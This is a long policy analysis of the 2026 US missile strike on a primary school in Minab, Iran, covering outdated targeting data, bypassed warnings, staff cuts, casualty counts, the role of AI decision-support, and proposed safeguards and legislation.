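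The published staff numbers cover different groups. The Intercept, drawing on the centre's annual report, reported that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, a cut of 78 per cent. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Neither count includes posts in other commands, the armed services or the Joint Staff, so the two figures don't show the size of the cut across the Pentagon.

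The cuts soon affected the handling of casualty reports. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to try the centre, which by then had nine people. The centre's annual report describes a study of lessons from the 2025 strikes in Yemen, but a defence official told The Intercept that staff were "boxed out" when they tried to examine the strikes themselves.

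The administration also removed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force in February 2025. These officers lead their services' legal branches, while lawyers on the operational staffs review individual targets, so nobody can trace a particular strike to the dismissals. But the dismissals might make junior lawyers more reluctant to object to a target.

### Reasons and objections

The Pentagon has said little in public about why it cut the programme. The centre's annual report attributes the end of the data platform to a "Department-wide realignment of priorities and resources", which explains little. Hegseth's general position is clearer. He wants a more lethal force that fights under fewer restrictions.

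Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands objected to the cuts on military grounds. They told the DoD Inspector General that losing the staff and money would increase the risk to American troops and missions as well as to civilians. A strike on a misidentified target wastes a munition, leaves the enemy unharmed and takes up staff time in the aftermath. The officials also warned of damaged alliances, stronger local resistance and longer wars. These objections apply even by Hegseth's own standard of military effectiveness, because a missile that hits a school instead of a naval base misses its military target. The Inspector General's evaluation did not test the officials' predictions against actual strikes.

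The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The Inspector General recommended that the policy office make a plan for complying with the law, and that the Joint Staff work with the centre to give the commands sample guidance on topics such as positive identification and countering bias. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the compliance plan was needed, and replied that reviews of the centre and the policy were under way.

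The Joint Staff's vice director partly agreed but wanted the word "expedite" removed, and asked the inspectors to write that the Pentagon's components continued to meet their legal duties. The inspectors answered that he had given no additional evidence for his objections, and marked both recommendations as unresolved.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building in Minab once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. It was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, which relied on satellite imagery and reporting by the New York Times. It became a primary school with murals along the yard. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from the town. The Guard's navy still used other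 buildings on the block, which remained lawful targets.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors had pointed out long-standing defects in 2020. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know.

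Staff reviewed the school several more times without correcting the record. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Kaine complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the building was separated from the base, and probably already showed its new walls and its own entrance. Old imagery is only part of the explanation, because someone also needed to compare those images with earlier ones and ask why the walls were there.

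The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the record to Central Command with the building still coded as a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026).

Commanders then had another chance to catch the error. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* described database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's earlier report that the alerts were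 part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

The military also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

CNN's sources are anonymous, and nobody has reported how many of the first day's targets carried a warning. The decision looks more reckless if only a few did, because staff could have checked those easily. If most did, checking them all might have delayed the attack by weeks, and staff may have come to treat the warnings as routine. But Iran did not force the Americans to hurry. The compound was a fixed, deliberate target that had been in their records for years.

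### The strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. The teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and started phoning their parents. At 10.15 state media announced that schools were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile hit at about 11.20, according to accounts that Airwars (2026) collected. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. At least two missiles hit the school, and Iran's education ministry counted three. Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

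American officials and reporters describe a failure to verify the target. None of them describes a commander who weighed the children's lives against the value of a naval base and misjudged. No collateral damage estimate for the strike has become public, but staff who mistook the school for a naval facility would not have counted the people inside as civilians, so neither a lower casualty cutoff nor a better blast model would have helped.

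The legal rule most directly at issue is therefore that planners must do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. An honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, so a prosecutor would care less about the outdated database record than about the warnings and what the commanders who bypassed them understood.

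### How many people died?

The day after the strike, Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths, and they soon raised the figure to 168. Later reports differ on whom that number includes. The Associated Press gives 168 as the total, while Cohen reports 168 children and 14 adults. A July letter from US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gives a lower number of children than Cohen and a higher total than the Associated Press.

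| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Senators' letter of July 2026, from Senator Schiff's office | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's count and the one by Airwars are the most reliable. The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 after investigators identified nearly all the victims, many by DNA. The dead were pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus. The lower number was also inconvenient for Iran's government, since the national football team still wore "168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup that summer. Airwars reached almost the same total by matching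 names across dozens of sources and reconstructing family relationships. The figure of 168 children probably arose because someone mistook an early total death toll for a count of pupils.

### Humans or AI?

People quickly suspected AI, because the military had used Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets that day. Within two weeks, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI in Iran. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed people familiar with the use of AI in the campaign and reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

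Albergotti (2026) defended the software in a Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him the compound would have been on a list analysts had built over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and already known. The analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made that error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

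The first part of this argument fits everything reported since. People misclassified the building before the military had Maven in its present form. The claim that AI would have done better is untested. In the process Albergotti describes, software compares images of a known target only after a human reviewer has flagged something odd. A language model asked to summarise the target's file might just have repeated that the building was military.

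The Pentagon's unpublished investigation may also have faulted the use of AI. Crust News, a site hostile to the administration, relays an October Bloomberg report that the investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Without the text, it is hard to tell what overreliance means here, and it need not mean that an algorithm picked the school. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven merged radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander who saw an outdated label on that up-to-date picture could easily assume that a person or a system had checked it.

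CNN's account suggests the opposite fault. If the platform correctly warned that its records were old and commanders dismissed the warning, they trusted the software too little at that moment, as the crew of the Vincennes had. Both faults could have occurred in the same strike, because people in a hurry for targets may accept a system's output when it offers a target and ignore it when it casts doubt on one. Asking whether humans or AI were to blame hides this possibility. To test it, investigators would need the platform's logs to establish what the screen showed, who saw the warning and how they dismissed it.

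The strike led some targeting experts to want more automation. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That would have been useful in Minab if the person had been allowed to delay the strike.

### Would the lost staff have caught the error?

A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Wes Bryant, who had led the centre's civilian-harm assessments, attributed it more specifically to the cuts stopping the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists, which everyone there knew were out of date. Military experts told Albergotti that a building identified as a school would have been removed from the target list. Adding the building to the no-strike list might therefore have protected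 it better than another warning, since commanders were already bypassing warnings.

There is also much evidence on the other side. The record was wrong throughout the programme's best years, and nobody corrected it. The centre had 40 people at most, and the military keeps target lists for much of the world. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. A current defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

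Central Command's reduced team was probably too small to review the first day's 1,000 targets properly, but large enough for a crude check that might have been sufficient in Minab. If each target needed an hour's review for signs of civilian use, ten people would finish in two and a half working weeks, and one person would need 25 weeks. But one person could spend five minutes on each target, looking at a public map and searching the web, and finish all 1,000 in about two weeks. Someone would still have had to ask for the check and give the reviewer access to the target list.

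The staff cuts removed one of the better chances of finding the error, though they did not create it. It is uncertain how likely the staff would have been to find it, and the bypassed warnings are a more direct explanation for the strike.

### The missing damage assessment

A U.S. battle damage assessment has three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. Staff completed both within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's three sources said commanders almost always order this stage right after a noteworthy strike. As of early July, more than four months after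 the Minab strike, nobody had ordered it.

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. The official said the initial review had made clear that the incident needed a thorough inquiry by a body independent of the agencies involved. This argument has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the faulty label and would have been reviewing the results of its own mistake.

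But the third stage does not assign blame, and one of Cohen's sources said the agency's analysis and the investigation could both have gone ahead. The investigators could have used the analysis as evidence and judged its reliability. The source thought senior leaders were in "damage control". In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources offer this episode as the motive, though no document has confirmed it.

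Whatever the reason for it, the delay kept information from commanders who were still bombing Iran and could have used it to avoid a similar mistake. Investigators interviewed the service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see what they had learned. The analyst's note from 2019 had similarly been useless because it never reached the people choosing targets.

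### One investigation and 13,629 munitions

In May, Cooper told Congress that Central Command knew of one active civilian casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" it had used against Iran. This compares investigations with individual bombs and missiles, so it doesn't show how many of those weapons harmed civilians. Several munitions can be involved in one incident, and at least two hit the school. The military also decides which incidents to investigate, and the word "active" excludes any case that Central Command had closed or never opened. The Arms Control Association reports that the campaign hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That target count is suspiciously close to the number of munitions, given that some targets were hit by several weapons.

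The coalition against Islamic State acknowledged civilian deaths in one of every 157 strikes in Iraq. The same rate in Iran would imply about 87 strikes that killed civilians if each of the 13,629 munitions were a separate strike, or about 22 if the average strike used four munitions. The wars differ too much for either number to serve as an estimate, but one investigation is well below both, and ground surveys suggest the Iraq rate was itself far too low.

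Cooper also said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the war, but these are allegations that need checking, and some may concern Israeli strikes. Central Command had one person left on its civilian-harm team to help check them, and the Pentagon had dropped the database that would have stored the results. Months later, the command told The Intercept that it had no updates on its investigations.

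### Where the investigation stands

A general officer from outside Central Command led the Minab investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May Cooper said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By June there was talk that the Pentagon might classify the report and never release it, according to an NBC News article republished as Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. Senators responded by drafting a provision to restrict most of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details (Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026)). Trump, who had blamed Iran in March, conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but he doubted that any report could be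 conclusive.

After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. The Minab case is more complicated, and the US official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay since April to the need to examine failures going back years. That could justify a long investigation, but it does not explain why a nearly finished report stayed with Central Command, whose commanders had approved the strike.

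Two accounts of the findings came out in the autumn, both partly through outlets with strong views. On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that Americans knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an obvious interest in the story, but a US official had already told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately.

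The second account is a Bloomberg article of 15 October. Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both relay it, so they count as one source. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be withheld until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. In early December, the Pentagon still did not appear to have released it.

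## What could keep the estimates honest under pressure?

Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. One possible safeguard is a warning that must be answered before anyone can dismiss it. Others would change what the estimate shows, who reviews it and what is legally required. The armed force that wants fewer limits would run most of these safeguards itself, so it matters how easily an unwilling command could make each one ineffective.

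### Warnings that block approval

A blocking warning keeps a target from moving to the next stage until somebody deals with it. If the newest image of a building is seven years old, an officer would have to supply a recent one or record a reason for going ahead without it. The aim is to make ignoring a warning at least as much trouble as checking it.

Hospitals have long experience with such alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts about prescriptions. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. Doctors gave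 up the order after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 14 per cent under the hospital's usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

Blocking therefore seems to work better than reminding, but it does harm when the warning is wrong. It also becomes impractical if warnings are too common. Suppose a force has 1,000 targets and each warning takes half an hour to resolve. If 5 per cent of the targets have a warning, five people can resolve the warnings in five hours. If 80 per cent do, the same five people need two working weeks, and their commander will look for a way to switch the warnings off.

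Aviation has an example of an institution disabling its own warning system. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The US aviation authority had disabled most of a system there that alerts controllers to low-flying aircraft, because it gave too many false alarms. Investigators listed the disabled system among the contributing factors.

A command could also keep the warnings on and approve a single reason, such as "operational necessity", for every target on the list. To prevent this, the platform could require a named officer to answer each warning separately and report the number of overrides to someone outside the command.

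### Expiry dates on target data

If information about a target had an expiry date, the platform would treat it as missing once that date passed. The target would become unverified again, and nobody could approve a strike on it until an analyst had reviewed it again. This would be most useful on maps built from merged databases, because these maps can hide how old a record is.

Some facts go out of date faster than others. A factory may stay a factory for years, but the number of people in a house can change within an hour. A force might let records of how many people are in a house expire after 30 minutes and records of a building's function expire after six months, then adjust those periods based on how often it finds that old records are wrong.

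An unwilling or hurried command can renew records without correcting them, as happened with the Minab school. A renewal should require a new image and an answer to a specific question, such as whether the building has a new wall or entrance. Even so, an analyst with 500 records to renew by Friday will be tempted to confirm whatever the file already contains. No armed force appears to have published a trial of expiry dates, so the argument for them is based on the kind of mistake they would catch.

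### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single number can hide the outcome a commander most needs to consider. Suppose ten people lived in a house before a war, and 80 per cent of the district's residents have since left. A formula like the one Israel used in Gaza would give an estimate of two. But families tend to leave together, so perhaps there is an 80 per cent chance that the house is empty and a 20 per cent chance that all ten people are inside. The average is still two, although there is no chance that exactly two people are inside.

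A strike that will probably kill nobody but has a one in five chance of killing ten people has an average toll of two. With a casualty cutoff of five, an officer could approve a hundred such strikes without asking anyone, and about 20 of them would kill ten people each. If the estimate gave the odds instead of the average, the officer would know what to look for before attacking. Giving the odds also suits the law better, because foreseeable harm counts even when it is unlikely.

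Some evidence from civilian life suggests that people use probability estimates well. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to decide whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Deciding whether to bomb a house is very different, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with targeting staff.

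A command could weaken this safeguard by comparing the cutoff with the bottom of the range. Staff could also make the ranges so wide that officers stop reading them. Only checking the ranges against actual death tolls can show whether they are honest. When staff give ranges they consider 90 per cent likely to contain the death toll, the true toll should fall inside the range about nine times out of ten.

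### Logs of changed inputs and repeated estimates

An inspector who reads only the approved files cannot see how many estimates the staff made before one fell below the cutoff. A useful log would keep every version of an estimate, with the time, the person who changed it, the old and new inputs and the reason. It would also record how staff responded to each warning and any changes to settings, such as the score at which a program marks somebody as a target.

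Such a log would help a reviewer tell good revisions from bad ones. If an estimate falls from 14 deaths to 8 because the planners chose a smaller bomb, the new plan probably saves lives. But if it falls because somebody raised the share of residents presumed to have left, without new intelligence, the residents are in as much danger as before.

Congress is considering a narrower requirement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft would require the systems it covers to record target selection data and logic. These records could show why a program recommended striking a building, but they might not show that an officer had rejected two higher casualty estimates before accepting a third.

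Staff could evade even a complete log by working out the estimate on paper and entering only the version that passes. They could also alter the record afterwards to make it look better. An air force lawyer alleged that this happened after the strike at Baghuz, but a later review rejected the allegation. A log that accepts additions but no deletions, with a copy held outside the command, would make such disputes easier to settle, though someone outside the command would still have to read it.

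### Reviewers outside the chain of command

The people who respond to warnings usually work for the commander who wants the strike. An independent reviewer would report to a different superior, who would also control the reviewer's promotion. For deliberate strikes, the reviewer could delay approval and refer doubtful cases upwards. Most dynamic strikes leave no time for this, so the reviewer would examine a random sample of them afterwards. The sample should include strikes estimated to fall below the casualty cutoff, because underestimates end up there.

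Independent reviewers achieve little without authority. The American officers who warned Israel about its occupancy formula knew the subject well and were outside the Israeli chain of command, but they could not stop a strike. Similarly, in 2026 officials declined to accept the recommendations of the Pentagon's own Inspector General in full.

A command can also deprive its reviewers of staff or information, and the Pentagon appears to have done both to its civilian protection centre. Assigning military lawyers to civilian jobs can leave fewer of them to review targets. *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed under NDAA* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren won bipartisan support for an inquiry into this practice.

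Congress could make reviewers harder to remove by setting a minimum number of them in law and giving them a right to see strike files. That would not guarantee good reviewers, since a defence secretary could still appoint people who rarely object.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

RAND and others have advised the Pentagon to compare its forecasts with what happened and correct the method. The comparison would also give staff a reason to be careful when they forecast zero deaths, because they would expect somebody to check.

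Which strikes the force investigates matters more than how many. Complaints and aerial video both give a skewed picture, so the force should choose strikes at random before anyone knows the result. It should then send people to the sites, or interview residents by phone where a visit is too dangerous.

Visiting a small random sample of strike sites could show which of two very different estimates is closer to the truth. In Iraq, the coalition's data showed civilian deaths in one strike out of 157, while Khan and Gopal's ground survey of three settlements found them in about one out of five. Among 50 randomly chosen strikes in similar settlements, investigators could expect to find about ten that killed civilians if the survey's rate was right, and would most likely find none if the official rate was right. Such visits are expensive and dangerous, but investigators would need to visit only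 a small fraction of the coalition's more than 34,000 strikes.

A command could spoil the comparison by classifying the dead men as fighters, so the investigators would need a definition of "civilian" that the command could not change. The command could also leave the results in a file, or put off the last stage of the review, as happened after the Minab strike.

### The 2009 restrictions in Afghanistan

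Pressure from above can also reduce civilian harm. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, ordered leaders at every level to limit air strikes on residential compounds. Troops could still use force to defend themselves. The United Nations mission there published annual counts of civilian deaths.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
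| Civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, killed in air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| American troops killed | 155 | About 315 | About 500 |
| American troops in the country at the end of the year | About 30,000 | About 70,000 | About 100,000 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69 per cent in two years, while the war was growing. Aircraft released more weapons in 2010 than in 2009, so a pause in the bombing does not explain the second year's drop. On average, each weapon released killed far fewer civilians. The restrictions are a likely cause, but improvements in the force's training and casualty tracking may also have helped. Over the same period, insurgents killed more civilians, and total civilian deaths rose.

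Some officers evaded the order. Two months after McChrystal issued it, a German colonel got aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, when none were. If self-defence is exempt from a limit, people will describe more strikes as self-defence, as Talon Anvil later did in Syria.

Many soldiers believed the restrictions were getting Americans killed. They often cited the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009, when American trainers and Afghan troops walked into an ambush and pleaded for artillery and air support that came too late. Three marines, a navy medic and several Afghans died, and an American soldier later died of his wounds. Military investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership in the battalion's command post. The rules may still have contributed, because an officer who fears punishment for killing civilians may hesitate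 even when the rules permit a strike.

The restrictions did not produce an obvious rise in risk to American troops, although they could have cost some lives in ways that don't show up in the totals. American deaths roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, but so did the number of troops, so the risk to each soldier stayed about the same. Many of the new troops went to the most violent provinces, and roadside bombs, which air support rarely prevents, caused more than half of the deaths. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the main limits but told subordinates not to add stricter ones without his permission. He evidently thought that some officers had gone further than the order required.

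McChrystal wanted fewer civilian deaths because he thought they were losing him the war. The same chain of command could have pushed the other way under a general who thought differently. Afghanistan therefore shows how effective a commander's priorities can be, but relying on them offers no protection when the commander changes.

### What lawful reliance on AI output requires

The law is supposed to keep the estimates honest. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, even when using software. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, works out what this duty means for a program like Lavender. He uses press reports about Lavender as an illustration, without vouching for them.

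Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the target list, so a careful final check does not excuse earlier carelessness. Somebody must decide which group the force may lawfully attack, choose a method for finding its members, select the features that supposedly identify them and set the threshold score. The force must then locate the right person.

The first practical step is to measure how often the program marks civilians as targets. If the rate is extremely high and staff do not correct it, using the program may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. If the rate is lower, the commander must consider whether an improvement is feasible. Suppose a slower version of the program would halve its errors. On a list of 1,000 people, it would remove 100 civilians if two in ten of those marked are civilians, but five if only one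 in a hundred is. The case for accepting the delay is much stronger at the higher rate.

The commander must also know how many real targets a stricter threshold would miss. In an example of Wolf's, 99 per cent of the people who match every feature are real targets, but half of all real targets do not match every feature. Accepting people who match 90 per cent of the features identifies more militants as targets, but also more civilians. When an officer lowers the threshold because the day's list of targets has run out, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described, the error rate changes and, by Wolf's reasoning, the force needs to measure it again.

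The human reviewer's contribution needs measuring too. A reviewer has little chance of retracing how a program combined hundreds of weak clues in the time military operations usually allow. The reviewer could instead ask whether the result looks plausible, or check information the program did not use. Checking new information is more promising because it adds evidence, which rereading the program's score does not. For example, the reviewer could listen to a man talk about his work.

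On Wolf's account, what is "feasible" depends partly on military drawbacks, and one drawback of careful review is that reviewers process fewer targets. A command that wants speed could therefore argue that careful review is not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. That reading is sensible, but states have not clearly accepted it. Even without it, a force would struggle to show that checking was not feasible when the attack could wait a day.

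### The gap between autonomous weapons and decision support

Much military AI regulation deals with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review of new autonomous weapons. A program that produces a thousand targets for people to approve can fall outside that review, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

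In 2026 several members of Congress tried to close the gap. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new text would require some governance of the decision-support systems used to plan strikes in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Meanwhile, the administration was loosening its own policies. Hegseth ordered in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and on 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

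### The proposals in Congress

The bills differ in how they would reach targeting software:

- The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, including those in which a person makes the final choice.
- Senator Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Congress would require any AI capability the Pentagon uses to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
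- The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, classes AI support for lethal targeting as "high-consequence". The Pentagon would have to test each such use realistically, keep records that investigators can audit and identify an accountable decision-maker with the practical ability to stop it.

Gillibrand's bill leaves approval to the Pentagon. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would certify in writing that a system met the requirements. González, a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, asked what purpose a law would serve if an official as enthusiastic about military AI as the current under secretary, Emil Michael, could sign off on lethal targeting support. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress 15 days before first using a system, but in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours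 afterwards, by which time the military could have hit the first thousand targets of a new war.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill is the proposal with the best prospects. Liang reports that the Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, taking most of the language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), it would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and to train staff to question and override a system's output. The House version is less detailed. One section would have the Pentagon extend its directive to systems that "materially influence" decisions about force.

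These measures would help with some of the failures described earlier. Testing in realistic conditions could reveal that a detector trained on desert data does badly in snow. But the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would do much of this work, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The repository would record software failures and near misses, but Just Security points out that few of the proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm. The repository might therefore omit a strike in which an accurate program helped to kill 20 civilians beside a militant, because the program did not malfunction.

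Most of the proposals also rely on a human decision as the main safeguard. The commanders who bypassed the warnings about Iranian targets were exercising their authority, so a rule that protects it would not have stopped them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). None of the Senate bills sets a minimum review time, limits the pace of strikes or systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before the Pentagon starts using a system.

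The defence bill has also moved slowly. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and the AI provisions could change or be dropped before then.

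### The United Nations exchanges

The UN General Assembly had called for informal talks on military AI, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch urged states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they had adopted rules to protect civilians. It wanted those rules to cover speed and scale, so that people would never have to handle more recommendations than they could properly consider. Such rules would address pace, which the American bills do not.

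Informal talks cannot bind anyone, and the states that gain most from fast targeting have the least reason to accept a moratorium. A moratorium would also be hard to verify. Central Command could not tell Airwars whether AI had helped select a particular strike, so a foreign inspector would be unlikely to find out without access to the logs.

### Limits set by suppliers

A company can refuse to let an armed force use its model in certain ways. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

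Those limits had little bearing on the failures in this field. They did not prevent staff from using Claude to help choose targets in Iran, because people still approved the strikes. A supplier could set more relevant conditions, such as complete logs or independent measurement of errors, but it could seldom check whether a classified headquarters met them.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Its AI chief said in a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work during an attack on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If only one company insists on a condition, that condition mostly determines whose model the military will use. It would have more force if Congress required it in every contract.

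### Do more checks cost lives?

Every check takes time, and delay can kill people. If a rocket crew will fire in five minutes, a ten-minute review gives it time to fire and endangers the people it is targeting. The Iraqi troops near the al-Jadida snipers were in immediate danger. Commanders may also reasonably worry that fighting more carefully will prolong the war and kill more people overall.

Military officials have argued that avoidable civilian harm hurts the attacker too. A missile that hits the wrong building is wasted, and the United States may not be able to replace it quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concluded that operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". Civilian harm can also make allies reluctant to cooperate, as the Dutch scandal over Hawija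 suggests.

The argument about wasted munitions works best for strikes on the wrong target. A bomb that kills a militant and his neighbours has still achieved the commander's aim, so avoiding waste gives no reason to spare the neighbours. The risk of retaliation may give one. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence and found that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The effect would probably be weaker in an air campaign, where the attacker has few troops nearby to hit.

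How much a check delays a strike also depends on when staff carry it out. A blocking warning on a dynamic strike may take minutes that soldiers under fire do not have. For a fixed target, staff can resolve the same warning months before a war. Correcting the record on the Minab compound in peacetime would not have delayed any strikes.
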